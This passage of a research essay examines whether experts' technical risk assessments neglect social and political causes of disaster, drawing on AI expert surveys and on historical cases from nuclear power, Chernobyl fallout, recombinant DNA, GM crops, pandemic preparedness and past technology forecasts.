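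The highest median, 20%, went to "other scenarios". Some respondents described the scenarios they had in mind, most of which had no public write-up at the time. The hostile superintelligence scenario had received far more scrutiny than the rest, but its median was no higher. So by 2020 there was already a gap between what researchers thought likely and what they had written about. But we can't tell from the survey how much of "other" was political, and its respondents included governance researchers, so it has the same limitation as the MIT panel.

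### What do machine learning researchers say?

People who publish technical papers on machine learning are closer to the experts whom the critics have in mind. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 of them in late 2023, all with recent work at one of six leading conferences or journals. About 15% of the people they contacted took part. They asked 1,345 respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The five that most often drew "substantial" or "extreme" concern were:

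| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| False information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
| Large-scale manipulation of public opinion | 79% |
| Dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations | 73% |
| Worse economic inequality | 71% |

Experts rated authoritarian control as high a risk as engineered viruses and other powerful tools, and rated inequality only slightly lower. We would not expect these ratings if technical training made people indifferent to politics.

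However, the experts did not have to prioritize among risks. They could have chosen "extreme" for all eleven scenarios, and they were not asked to choose between, for example, running a pathogen test and studying authoritarian governments. Grace and colleagues also point out that respondents could be concerned about a scenario because they thought it likely, because they thought it would be disastrous, or both. The five scenarios in the table are also mostly harms, so an engineer could be very worried about authoritarian rule without considering how competition or weak regulation might bring it about.

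The survey's estimates of extinction risk varied with the wording of the question. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. When Grace and colleagues asked another group about the same outcome as a result of humans' inability to control AI, the median was 10%. The second question covers only some of the ways AI advances could cause that outcome, so its probability should be no higher. Naming a technical cause may have made the danger easier to imagine. If so, a survey that describes technical causes more vividly than political ones could itself create the bias toward technical risks that it was meant to measure.

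Some surveys leave the political causes out altogether. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with nine statements, such as that AI's catastrophic risks are overstated. The answers formed two clusters. Some experts saw AI as a controllable tool, and others saw it as an agent that might escape control. Professions differed sharply on some statements, as these averages on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) show:

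| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Only about 9% of the respondents, or roughly ten people, were safety researchers, and most of them came from a single fellowship programme. The gaps are large, but figures from so few people are rough.

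None of the nine statements mentions competition, regulation or concentrated power. Field took them from objections raised in 42 earlier interviews, in which the interviewer had presented the standard arguments for existential risk from AI. Because those arguments were narrow, so were the objections and the resulting questionnaire. Field classified the statement about turning AI off as technical, although a company with a working off switch might refuse to use it because the system was making money.

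Some respondents still raised social causes when they could write freely. Asked about the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk, one replied that the pressing danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another said it was a mistake to think only of rogue AI and ignore structural harms that build up slowly, such as rising inequality and the loss of a shared view of the world. Two selected comments can't show how common such views are, but they do show that respondents may leave out politics because of how the questionnaire is written.

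### Do forecasts differ by profession?

The best available comparison between professions comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025. Every month, the institute asks experts and members of the public for numerical forecasts (Forecasting Research Institute, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The experts include computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists. The panel also includes superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions.

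The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reported no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, and industry and policy professionals after three rounds of questions. If a technical background led people to misjudge society in a consistent way, computer scientists should have differed from economists. The lack of a difference is evidence against attributing any neglect of social and political causes to discipline alone.

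It isn't strong evidence on political risks, though. Those early rounds were largely about AI's progress, adoption and effects, and professions that agree about the speed of adoption might still disagree about coups. People who join such a panel also follow AI closely and probably read many of the same reports. And the professions could all agree and still be wrong.

One of the early questions asked what share of panellists would, at the end of 2030, say that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute at first presented the average answers as the probabilities of those scenarios, but later corrected this. The two can differ because a forecaster who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" could still think rapid progress has almost no chance. The mistake doesn't affect the institute's other questions, but it is a reason to check exactly what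 experts were asked before comparing their answers.

By 2026 the panel had covered security and geopolitics as well as the economy. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey from May and June of that year, in which both experts and superforecasters thought a major harmful event driven by AI was more likely than not by 2050. For many questions, the institute asked for forecasts under particular scenarios of AI progress, which helps separate the danger that rapid progress adds from the danger that exists anyway. This partly answers Grilo's objection to the MIT study. But the forecast probability of a major event doesn't show how much weight the forecaster gave to rivalry or weak regulation as causes.

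### Highly rated but rarely covered

Experts give competition and concentrated power high risk ratings, yet few of the documents in the AI Risk Repository's first version mentioned competition, and none of the company frameworks lists concentration of power. Part of the gap may come from comparing different people. The nine panellists from frontier companies were a small minority of the MIT panel, and the staff who write the frameworks may see these risks differently from the panel as a whole.

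Another possible reason is that companies see political risks as somebody else's job. The MIT panel mostly disagreed. When asked how responsible different groups were for addressing each risk, the experts gave developers of general-purpose AI a median score of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly all of the 24 risks, and gave governments, regulators and standards bodies similar scores. Some panellists dissented, including one who argued that chatbot makers should not have to protect call-centre workers, because the businesses that replace those workers choose to do so.

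Some of the remedies are certainly beyond a developer's safety team. MIT FutureTech's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* suggests that competition between companies, the replacement of human labour and market concentration may call for competition policy and labour protections, alongside technical safeguards. A company can't enforce competition law against itself, but it could disclose who has access to its most capable internal models and who can overrule the safety team. Outsiders need both facts to judge the risk.

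The MIT group plans to examine public documents from influential AI developers and other large companies to see whether their responses are in proportion to experts' concern, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). Counting the commitments on each risk that an outsider could check would measure a company's response better than counting how often it mentions the risk.

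## What did technical risk assessments of nuclear power, biotechnology and pandemics miss?

Unlike AI, some older technologies have been around long enough to test experts' claims about their dangers. Engineers estimated how often nuclear reactors would melt down, and a few reactors later melted down. Government scientists advised sheep farmers on radioactive fallout, biologists judged the dangers of moving genes between species, and health experts ranked countries' readiness for a pandemic a few months before one began.

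### How engineers estimated the chance of a meltdown

In the early 1970s, the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Its officials wanted to convince the public that reactor accidents were very unlikely, writes the historian Tom Wellock in NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011). (The NRC, or Nuclear Regulatory Commission, took over regulation in 1975.) The officials recruited Norman Rasmussen, an MIT professor of nuclear engineering, to direct the first large probabilistic risk assessment of a reactor, NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400. His team of about sixty people, mostly scientists and engineers, spent three years on the study. They analysed two plants in detail and applied the results to the hundred they expected to be running by about 1980.

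They had no meltdowns to count, because American plants of this type had run for only about 200 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) without one. They therefore worked from the parts up, with two kinds of diagram:

- An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a broken cooling pipe. It then branches at each safety system, depending on whether that system works.
- A fault tree starts with the failure of one safety system and works backwards to the broken pumps, stuck valves and human mistakes that could cause it.

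Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, and that the emergency cooling fails if both of its pumps fail or if one valve sticks. Each pump fails 1 time in 20 and the valve 3 times in 400. Then

P(cooling fails) ≈ (1/20 × 1/20) + 3/400 = 1/100

and the chance of a meltdown by this route is 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000 a year. Rasmussen's team screened thousands of such routes and added up the ones that mattered. They arrived at one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years. Most meltdowns, they calculated, would kill nobody. They put the risk of a reactor accident killing a thousand people, with a hundred plants running, at about the same level as that of a meteorite doing so.

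The team included operators and maintenance workers in the fault trees as error rates, treating them much as they treated valves. The fault trees leave out managers, owners and regulators, though a passage on the study's limits mentions them. The team expected newer plants to be safer, and added that this "depends strongly" on competent, well-supported regulators and safety research. They did not estimate how likely a country was to have these. They also left out sabotage because they found no convincing way to calculate its probability, but said they believed it would be difficult to sabotage a reactor on a scale that harmed the public.

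### What the Lewis review found

Critics attacked the numbers so strongly that the NRC appointed a panel, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review them. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, thought the method was sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. They could not tell whether the estimate of 1 in 20,000 was too high or too low, but they were sure that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the margin of error.

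The team made mistakes in both directions. It dealt poorly with failures that share a cause, the same problem as in the earlier calculation about two safeguards under one management, and it gave operators too little credit for improvising. A 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama showed both faults. A worker's mistake started the fire, which could disable several safety systems at once because builders had broken the rules for keeping their cables apart. The staff improvised and saved the reactor.

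Lewis and colleagues admitted that none of them had professional expertise in human error, but outside specialists told them that the study's estimates of it were good, considering how little data there was. The engineers therefore seem to have done fairly well on the most obviously human part of the problem.

The team did worse on the awkward organisational question of whether companies were building reactors to specification. One member, E. Gilbert, said the team could either collect only evidence that quality control was adequate or examine the defects inspectors had actually found. Gilbert recommended the second approach and wrote up the material, but the published study left out the whole section. The team said it wasn't relevant to the task. Gilbert also approved of the omission, but told the reviewers this was because opponents of nuclear power could have misused the facts. Lewis and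 colleagues rejected the accusation of dishonesty, though they strongly disapproved of anyone having considered the first approach. One of the seven reviewers, the physicist Frank von Hippel, dissociated himself from that part of the review.

This is stronger evidence for the critics than a missing term in an equation. The team had information about an organisational cause of accidents, and at least one member thought withholding it was right because of how the public might react.

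The industry's analysts disputed the rest of the criticism. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* concluded that Rasmussen's estimate was most likely 12 times too high, although its error range was 13 times too narrow. *WASH-1400* (1981) cites a report in which the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the industry's research body, concluded that the range was perhaps too narrow, but not necessarily by as much as Lewis thought. The NRC sided with Lewis and disowned the study's executive summary two months before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island.

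### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. The operators mistakenly thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. As a result, about half the core melted, though little radioactivity got out.

Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and operator error as major contributors to the risk of a meltdown, and the Three Mile Island accident combined them. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's priorities for research and regulation did not adequately reflect that finding, but the NRC hadn't adjusted. The accident is therefore evidence that technical assessors did not miss the danger. It restored the method's reputation, and by 1982 the NRC's chairman was calling the method important for licensing and inspections.

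But the fault trees did not include the reasons operators would make that mistake. President Carter's commission on the accident, led by John Kemeny, found that operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had done much the same thing in 1977. They cut back the cooling after a valve stuck open, though this caused no serious damage. An engineer at the company that had designed both reactors urged it to send out clearer instructions, but they did not reach Three Mile Island in time.

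In a later account quoted by MIT Technology Review, Kemeny described a witness who was proud of improving a manufacturer's training programme. The most important improvement was a rule that "no engineer is allowed to participate in the training of operators", because operators couldn't understand engineers. Kemeny's commission concluded unanimously that the industry and the NRC needed fundamental changes in people and attitudes.

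An error rate in a fault tree can't easily represent a failure to send a letter. The letter would have made the same mistake less likely at every plant with that design, so the failure to send it made all of those plants more dangerous. An analyst who treated operator errors at each plant as random and independent would have missed this connection.

### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, a tsunami about 14 metres high struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Its owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had prepared for one less than 6 metres high. The plant lost power, the cooling stopped and three reactor cores melted.

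An independent commission set up by the Japanese parliament called the Fukushima accident "clearly 'manmade'", Scientific American reported. The commission's summary, reproduced in beSpacific's *Report*, traces the root causes to organisational and regulatory systems "that supported faulty rationales for decisions and actions" rather than to any individual's incompetence. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*, the commission described the relationship between TEPCO and its regulator as "regulatory capture", meaning the regulator served the company it was supposed to control.

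The commission's most damaging evidence was that TEPCO and the regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. In 2008, TEPCO's own staff calculated that a tsunami could exceed 15 metres, but managers asked for more research and did not build a higher wall. This evidence does not depend on the commission members' professions, although perhaps such a group was bound to find a social cause. Only two of the ten members were scientists, and the others included lawyers, doctors, a diplomat, a journalist and a local resident.

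TEPCO's technical staff did find the hazard, as people had in the disasters that Kroll and colleagues cite. But anyone in 2009 estimating the chance of a meltdown also needed to know how the company treated unwelcome calculations.

Japan responded partly with more technical assessment. Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues report that the regulator now requires companies to carry out a probabilistic risk assessment every five years and publish it. This makes some sense, because a published number is harder for managers to ignore than an internal one.

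### Did reactors melt more often than predicted?

*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts between 3 and 5 core-damage events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years worldwide. The lower figure treats the three Fukushima reactors as one event. A looser definition of core damage that includes early and smaller reactors brings the total to about 8.

If accidents are independent and the true rate is constant, the number of accidents follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events. The chance of at least *k* accidents when the expected number is *m* is

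P(at least *k*) = 1 − e<sup>−*m*</sup>(1 + *m* + *m*²/2! + … + *m*<sup>*k*−1</sup>/(*k*−1)!)

At Rasmussen's rate, 15,000 reactor-years should produce 0.75 meltdowns. The table also shows a rate twice as high, which *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* uses as a conservative figure. The American row is based on an assumed total of roughly 5,000 reactor-years to date.

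| Record | Accidents | Chance of at least that many at 1 in 20,000 | At 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 22% | 39% |
| World, Fukushima counted once | 3 | 4% | 19% |
| World, Fukushima counted three times | 5 | 0.1% | 2% |
| World, loosest definition | 8 | about 0.0001% | 0.02% |

The answer depends heavily on which reactors and accidents are counted. Rasmussen's team studied American water-cooled reactors, and the American record is compatible with their estimate. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in 1986 had a design they never examined. The last two rows also exaggerate the evidence, because the formula treats the loss of three reactors at Fukushima as three independent accidents, although a single tsunami caused them all.

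The study's charts gave its accident probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five either way. At five times the central rate, we would expect 3.75 meltdowns in 15,000 reactor-years, close to what happened. The world record therefore fits the central estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year poorly, but fits the range around it much better.

Some statisticians are more critical of later assessments. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) cites several studies and concludes that the industry's method dramatically underestimates the risk of accidents. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* estimates that the method understates the risk of accidents costing more than a billion dollars by a factor of about 100. Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?*, give a mathematical reason to expect underestimates. The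 standard calculation can't account for dependence between a reactor's protections and the events that make them necessary. At Fukushima, for example, the wave that created the need for emergency power also flooded the generators.

That dependence was physical, and a better technical analysis could have included it. If the observed rate is higher than the predicted one, assessors missed something, but it may not have been politics. In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (2018), Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, one of whom worked at a Swiss nuclear plant, recommend combining the engineers' models with statistics on real incidents. This works whatever the missing cause is, because the statistics include incidents due to bad management along with the others.

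### Cumbrian sheep after Chernobyl

In May 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium from Chernobyl on the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. British government scientists expected contamination in sheep to fall quickly. In June, ministers banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected area for three weeks, then extended the ban indefinitely. The last restrictions in Britain did not end until 2012.

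Brian Wynne, a sociologist at Lancaster University, interviewed the farmers and, in a 1992 paper, *Misunderstood Misunderstanding*, described what had gone wrong. The scientists had based their prediction on studies of clay soils, which bind caesium chemically so that plants can't take it up. The Cumbrian hills have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays available to the grass. Sheep ate the contaminated grass, returned the caesium to the ground and ate it again.

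This first mistake was one of soil chemistry. The farmers had not predicted it either. Their knowledge mattered for the advice that followed, which assumed a kind of farming that didn't exist there:

- Officials suggested keeping lambs on the cleaner grass of the valleys for longer. Farmers knew that the valleys had too little grass, and that overgrazing them would damage the next year's flock.
- One adviser proposed feeding the sheep straw, which farmers said no sheep would eat.
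- Scientists tested whether spreading a clay mineral on the ground would lock up the caesium, and fenced sheep into plots to compare them. Farmers warned that hill sheep lose condition when penned in, which would spoil the comparison. The scientists later abandoned the experiment.

Some farmers suspected that part of the contamination was old and came from Sellafield, the nuclear site on the Cumbrian coast where a reactor had caught fire in 1957. Officials replied that the mixture of caesium isotopes identified it as Chernobyl's. They later conceded that only about half came from Chernobyl, and the rest from other sources such as weapons tests and the 1957 fire. Farmers who remembered official secrecy about that fire had treated the confident denials as a reason for suspicion. Wynne thought this was rational because people usually can't check a scientific claim themselves, so they judge it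 partly by the record of the institution that makes it.

In the officials' defence, their main task was to keep contaminated meat out of shops, and the ban did that. They also had to give advice within weeks on a problem with no British precedent. They had some reason to be wary of what farmers said, because the farmers had money at stake. Scientists are supposed to correct wrong forecasts when measurements come in, although the officials would have lost less trust if they had admitted from the start how uncertain they were.

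The case is often cited to show that the public knows things experts don't. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans later objected that these farmers weren't ordinary members of the public, but experts without formal qualifications who had spent their lives managing sheep on those hills. This reading seems right, because a random group of citizens from London would not have known about the straw. It implies that the government had consulted too few kinds of expert.

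### What Asilomar left off the agenda

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Some worried that an altered bacterium, such as one carrying a gene from a tumour virus, might escape and spread. They asked colleagues to pause certain experiments, and in February 1975 about 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could resume.

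The biologists agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. For riskier work, they wanted sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside. The US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into rules in 1976, then relaxed them within a few years as the feared hazards failed to appear. After half a century of such experiments around the world, nobody has traced an epidemic to ordinary recombinant DNA research, so if anything the biologists overestimated the technical danger.

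The organisers had kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda, so the biologists studied the risk of an accident, which didn't happen, and not the risk of deliberate misuse. At the time, the Soviet Union was already secretly building a huge biological weapons programme, in breach of a treaty it had signed. Its scientists used the new genetic methods to make bacteria more resistant to antibiotics.

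The participants could not fairly have been expected to discover the Soviet biological weapons programme, which Western intelligence services struggled to understand for years. Governments had just negotiated a treaty on such weapons, and a few days of discussion among biologists was unlikely to improve it. The narrow agenda also helped make an agreement possible. Its drawbacks are harder to judge, but it helped to establish laboratory safety as the main question about genetic engineering. Questions about who would own and control the technology were left to be settled elsewhere, and soon were, through companies and patents.

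In February 2025, about 300 people met at the same place for the anniversary. They included social scientists, lawyers, ethicists and security specialists as well as biologists. This time the programme included biological weapons, along with artificial intelligence and organisms designed for release into the environment, where laboratory containment doesn't help. The participants produced appeals on many subjects, whereas their predecessors had produced one set of rules. It is much too early to know whether this wider group identified the right dangers. Their longer list is more likely to include the next disaster, but it gives less guidance on what to do first.

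### GM crops: right about the food

Genetically modified (GM) crops went on general sale in the mid-1990s. Regulators and most scientists judged the approved varieties as safe to eat as conventional food, and that judgement has held up. *Genetically Engineered Crops*, a 2016 US National Academies review of hundreds of studies, found no substantiated evidence that these foods were riskier to human health than other foods. The public remained much less convinced than scientists. In a Pew Research Center poll published in 2015, 88% of members of a large American scientific society thought GM food generally safe, compared with 37% of American adults.

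The narrow assessment correctly found that the food was safe to eat, despite widespread public fear that it wasn't. This is the strongest case here against the idea that technical experts usually underestimate danger.

Assessors did less well where safety depended on how people would behave. In 1998, American regulators approved a maize variety called StarLink for animal feed only, because they couldn't rule out that one of its proteins caused allergies. They assumed too readily that farmers, grain merchants and food companies would keep it apart from other maize. In 2000, campaigners found it in taco shells, and companies recalled hundreds of products. Government doctors tested people who reported reactions and found no evidence that StarLink had caused them.

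Herbicide-resistant weeds are a similar problem. Many GM crops tolerate a particular herbicide, so farmers can spray a whole field without killing the crop. Because so many farmers relied on the same herbicide year after year, resistant weeds spread, and the National Academies called them a major agricultural problem. No test on a single plant could have measured this danger, because it came from thousands of farmers each making the cheapest choice.

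The companies also failed to foresee how strongly Europeans would reject the crops. GM ingredients reached Britain in 1996. That same year the British government, which had long insisted that beef was safe, admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably infected people. Supermarkets soon began to remove GM products, and from 1998 to 2004 the European Union approved no new GM crops. In 1999 Robert Shapiro, chief executive of the leading GM seed company, Monsanto, told a Greenpeace conference that the company had probably antagonised more people than it had persuaded.

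Public rejection of genetically modified food was not a failure of risk assessment, although critics sometimes count it as one, because a toxicologist who finds a tomato safe is not predicting whether people will buy it. Monsanto's investors needed to know both, but they had a reliable answer only about safety. A safety assessment needs to cover the public's reaction only where that reaction changes the danger. It did with mad cow disease, because people who no longer trusted official advice might also ignore a true warning.

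### The country that was best prepared for a pandemic

In October 2019, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, working with the Economist Intelligence Unit, published the first Global Health Security Index. They scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, their health systems, their compliance with international standards, and political and other risks. The average score was 40 out of 100, and the United States ranked first with 83.5, followed by Britain. COVID-19 appeared within months and eventually killed more than a million Americans.

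*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, published in *The Lancet* in 2022, tested this and other preparedness scores against outcomes in 177 countries up to September 2021, adjusting for differences such as age and wealth. The scores showed no meaningful association with infection rates or with the share of infected people who died. But countries where more people trusted the government, or one another, had fewer infections, and so did countries with less corruption. According to the paper, if the link with trust was causal, raising trust in government everywhere to at least Denmark's level might have prevented about 13% of the world's infections, and raising trust between people to that level might have prevented about 40%.

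The link between trust and infections may not be causal. Trusting societies differ from others in many ways, and good government probably both raises trust and controls epidemics. Still, this is an unusually direct test of whether technical risk assessments miss social causes of failure. Experts had measured mostly laboratories, plans and laws, but trust predicted infections better.

A year later, Jorge Ledesma and colleagues reached a more favourable result for the index in *BMJ Global Health*. They looked at excess deaths, the number above what a normal year would bring, because many countries failed to count COVID-19 deaths properly. Suppose one country loses 100 people per 100,000 but reports only 10, while a better-prepared country loses 60 and reports 55. The better-prepared country appears more than five times worse in official figures. It may also have an older population, and COVID-19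 killed mainly old people. After correcting for both problems, Ledesma and colleagues found that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths.

Several of these researchers had worked on the index, so they had a stake in the answer, but their corrections are reasonable. The *Lancet* group had also tried to correct for poor reporting. The two results don't flatly contradict each other, because the *Lancet* group studied infections and the death rate among the infected, while Ledesma's group studied total deaths over a different period. Preparedness may save lives in ways that infection rates don't show. Even so, the United States did much worse than one would expect from its first place on the index.

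The Global Health Security Index includes public confidence in government in its scoring. In the 2021 edition, the United States got the lowest possible score on that measure but still ranked first overall. The index came with a warning that it measures a country's capacities and can't predict whether its leaders will use them.

The problem was therefore that averaging gave trust too little weight. In a simplified example with ten equally weighted measures, a country that scores 90 on nine of them and 0 on trust averages 81, an excellent result. Averaging implies that a good laboratory can make up for people ignoring its findings. If a response instead fails whenever any one measure fails, multiplying the scores is closer to the truth, and the same country scores 0. Reality is presumably somewhere in between, but a reader who sees only the 81 can't tell that the assessors knew about the low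 trust.

### Cases that became famous because something went wrong

Past disasters are a biased sample to draw lessons from. There are many books about Three Mile Island, but hardly anyone studies the reactors that ran for forty years without trouble. If assessors overlooked the same social causes at those reactors, that oversight does not explain why the reactor at Three Mile Island partially melted down.

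Suppose that assessors miss a social driver in 600 of 1,000 projects, and that 1% of projects end in disaster whether or not assessors missed one. Inquiries into the ten disasters will find a missed social driver in six, and readers of the reports will conclude that missing one is dangerous, although in this example it makes no difference. Now suppose that it does matter, and that disaster follows in 1.5% of the projects with a missed driver and 0.25% of the others. There will again be ten disasters, nine of them with a missed driver. With so few cases, it is already difficult to tell six out of ten from nine out of ten. To interpret either count, we would also need to know the share of all projects in which assessors missed a social driver (60% in this example), and nobody has collected that figure.

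Inquiries make the bias worse because investigators know the outcome. Every large organisation has ignored memos and overruled engineers. After an accident, somebody finds a memo that correctly warned of it, while memos that warned of things that never happened go unexamined.

Counting accidents soon after one has happened can also mislead. The figure of 3 to 5 core-damage events comes from a paper posted in 2012, soon after Fukushima had raised the total and drawn attention to the subject. Reactors have since run for several thousand more reactor-years without another meltdown. At Rasmussen's rate, the chance of at least three accidents in about 20,000 reactor-years is about 8%, twice the chance in 15,000.

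Comparing a disaster with a nearly identical case that went well can correct some of this. The Onagawa nuclear plant was closer to the centre of the 2011 earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi, and the tsunami there was about as high. But its owner, Tohoku Electric, had built it almost 15 metres above the sea, after engineers studied records of old tsunamis and one of them insisted on a wide margin. Onagawa shut down safely, and local people sheltered there. Both plants had the same captured national regulator, so regulatory capture can't be the whole explanation for Fukushima. The outcomes differed because the two companies responded differently to their engineers' warnings.

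Pairs like this are rare, but forecasts recorded before the outcome is known avoid the problem more generally, because the record includes the correct ones as well as the failures.

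## Do technology forecasts err more about society than about technology?

Frank Geels and Wim Smit, two Dutch researchers who study how technology and society shape each other, went through old predictions about technology to find out why they had failed. In "Failed technology futures" (2000), they describe several recurring mistakes:

- Forecasters expect a new technology to replace an old one. Computers were going to do away with office paper, but for years offices used more of it because printing had become so easy.
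- They hold people's activities constant. Working from home should cut traffic by the length of the commute, unless people use the time they save to drive somewhere else.
- They treat an activity as nothing more than a practical task. Anyone who saw shopping purely as a way to get goods would have expected online ordering to empty the shops much sooner.
- They assume that people will accept a device because it works. AT&T opened a video telephone service in three American cities in 1964, and hardly anyone used it.
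- They project the enthusiasms of their own time. In 1958, when nuclear power was fashionable, Ford showed a model of a car with room for a small reactor.
- They miss changes of direction in the technology itself. In the 1960s, many people expected homes to rent time on huge central computers, and few expected the personal computer.
- They believe promoters, who exaggerate because they need money and attention. In 1954, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission promised electricity "too cheap to meter".

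Of the mistakes Geels and Smit list, only the missed change of direction is mainly about technology. The others are about people and institutions, which supports the argument made by critics of technical risk assessment. But Geels and Smit chose predictions that had failed, so their list can't show how often forecasters are wrong about society.

### Counting the hits

The most direct comparison is Wise (1976), *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, which checked predictions Americans made in those years and found that fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

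That supports the critics, though perhaps less than it seems to, because a prediction about a technology's effects often depends on the technology arriving. Suppose a forecaster is right 60% of the time about whether an invention will arrive, and right 60% of the time about what people will do with it if it does. The forecaster will score 60% on technology and only 36% on effects, despite being equally good at both.

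In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) graded 435 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, taken from 16 documents. A forecast counted as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 was successful if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. If the forecaster gave a range of dates, the event had to fall inside it.

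| Subject | Forecasts graded | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 135 | 56 | 41% |
| Natural resources | 25 | 10 | 40% |
| Technology | 128 | 47 | 37% |
| Energy | 32 | 10 | 31% |
| Environment | 24 | 7 | 29% |
| Economy | 91 | 17 | 19% |

Mullins calculated that random guesses would succeed about 21% of the time, so the economic forecasts did no better than guessing. However, the population forecasts, which are also about society, did best. Population changes slowly, and most of the people who will be alive in fifteen years have already been born. Together, the population and economic forecasts succeeded 32% of the time, compared with 37% for the technology forecasts, and chance could easily produce that gap.

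Mullins suspected that weak methods were part of the reason for the poor economic results. About 53% of the economic forecasts came from games and scenarios, a method that succeeded 30% of the time across all subjects. Another 37% came from models (38% success) and 10% from quantitative methods (48%). If only the method mattered, the success rate for the economy would have been about

0.53 × 30% + 0.37 × 38% + 0.10 × 48% ≈ 35%

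The actual rate was roughly half that, so the choice of method explains little of the shortfall. A better reason for caution is that the 91 economic forecasts came from only eight documents. Forecasts in the same document share assumptions, so one surprise, such as the 1973 oil crisis, could make dozens of them wrong at once.

Mullins's study has no category for politics, so it shows that economies are hard to predict, but not whether forecasters misjudge regulation, rivalry between states or the concentration of power.

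### The RAND panels of 1964

One of the documents Mullins graded did cover politics. In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) describe an early Delphi study at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation with close ties to the military. They sent questionnaires to six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. 82 experts took part, and each panel answered four rounds of questions about two months apart.

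By Mullins's rule, only 10 or 11 of the experts' 61 graded forecasts succeeded (the published count and percentage disagree slightly). Some of the failures were purely technical. *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), a look back at the study for RAND, mentions a panellist who expected armies to control gravity and lift enemy troops off the ground.

The population forecast shows how experts can predict a technology correctly and still misjudge a social outcome. The experts largely agreed about when simple contraceptives would become available, and Bauman counts oral contraception among the study's successes. They were much less sure how many people would use them. According to Bauman, the experts expected the world to reach 8 billion people around 2100, but it had 7.8 billion by 2020. Misjudging people's willingness to use birth control may have caused this error,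 although the experts also had to guess at medical progress and food supply.

The war panel's median estimates were a 10% chance of another major war within ten years and a 25% chance within twenty-five. The panel thought such a war was much more likely to start from a political crisis or a smaller war that escalated than from a surprise attack. Its members also proposed 42 ways to prevent war, so they clearly considered politics. No such war came, but as with AI catastrophes, that is only weak evidence about whether their estimates were right.

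### When the grader leaves society out

In 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002), eight expert judges rated each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that came true) to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), and a forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better (Muehlhauser, 2016, *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*). About 45% met this standard, although Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the forecasts.

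Forecasts about computers and communication were about 80% accurate, while those in every other field were 50% accurate or less. Such a large difference within technology could easily hide a difference in accuracy between forecasts about technology and forecasts about society.

The judges also gave the same low marks to technical and social mistakes. Two of the four worst forecasts were about human hibernation, which nobody has made work. Another was about using nuclear explosives for excavation and mining. American engineers had already dug a huge crater with one in 1962, five years before the book came out. The American programme ended because of fallout, cost and public opposition, so on this forecast Kahn and Wiener were wrong mainly about society.

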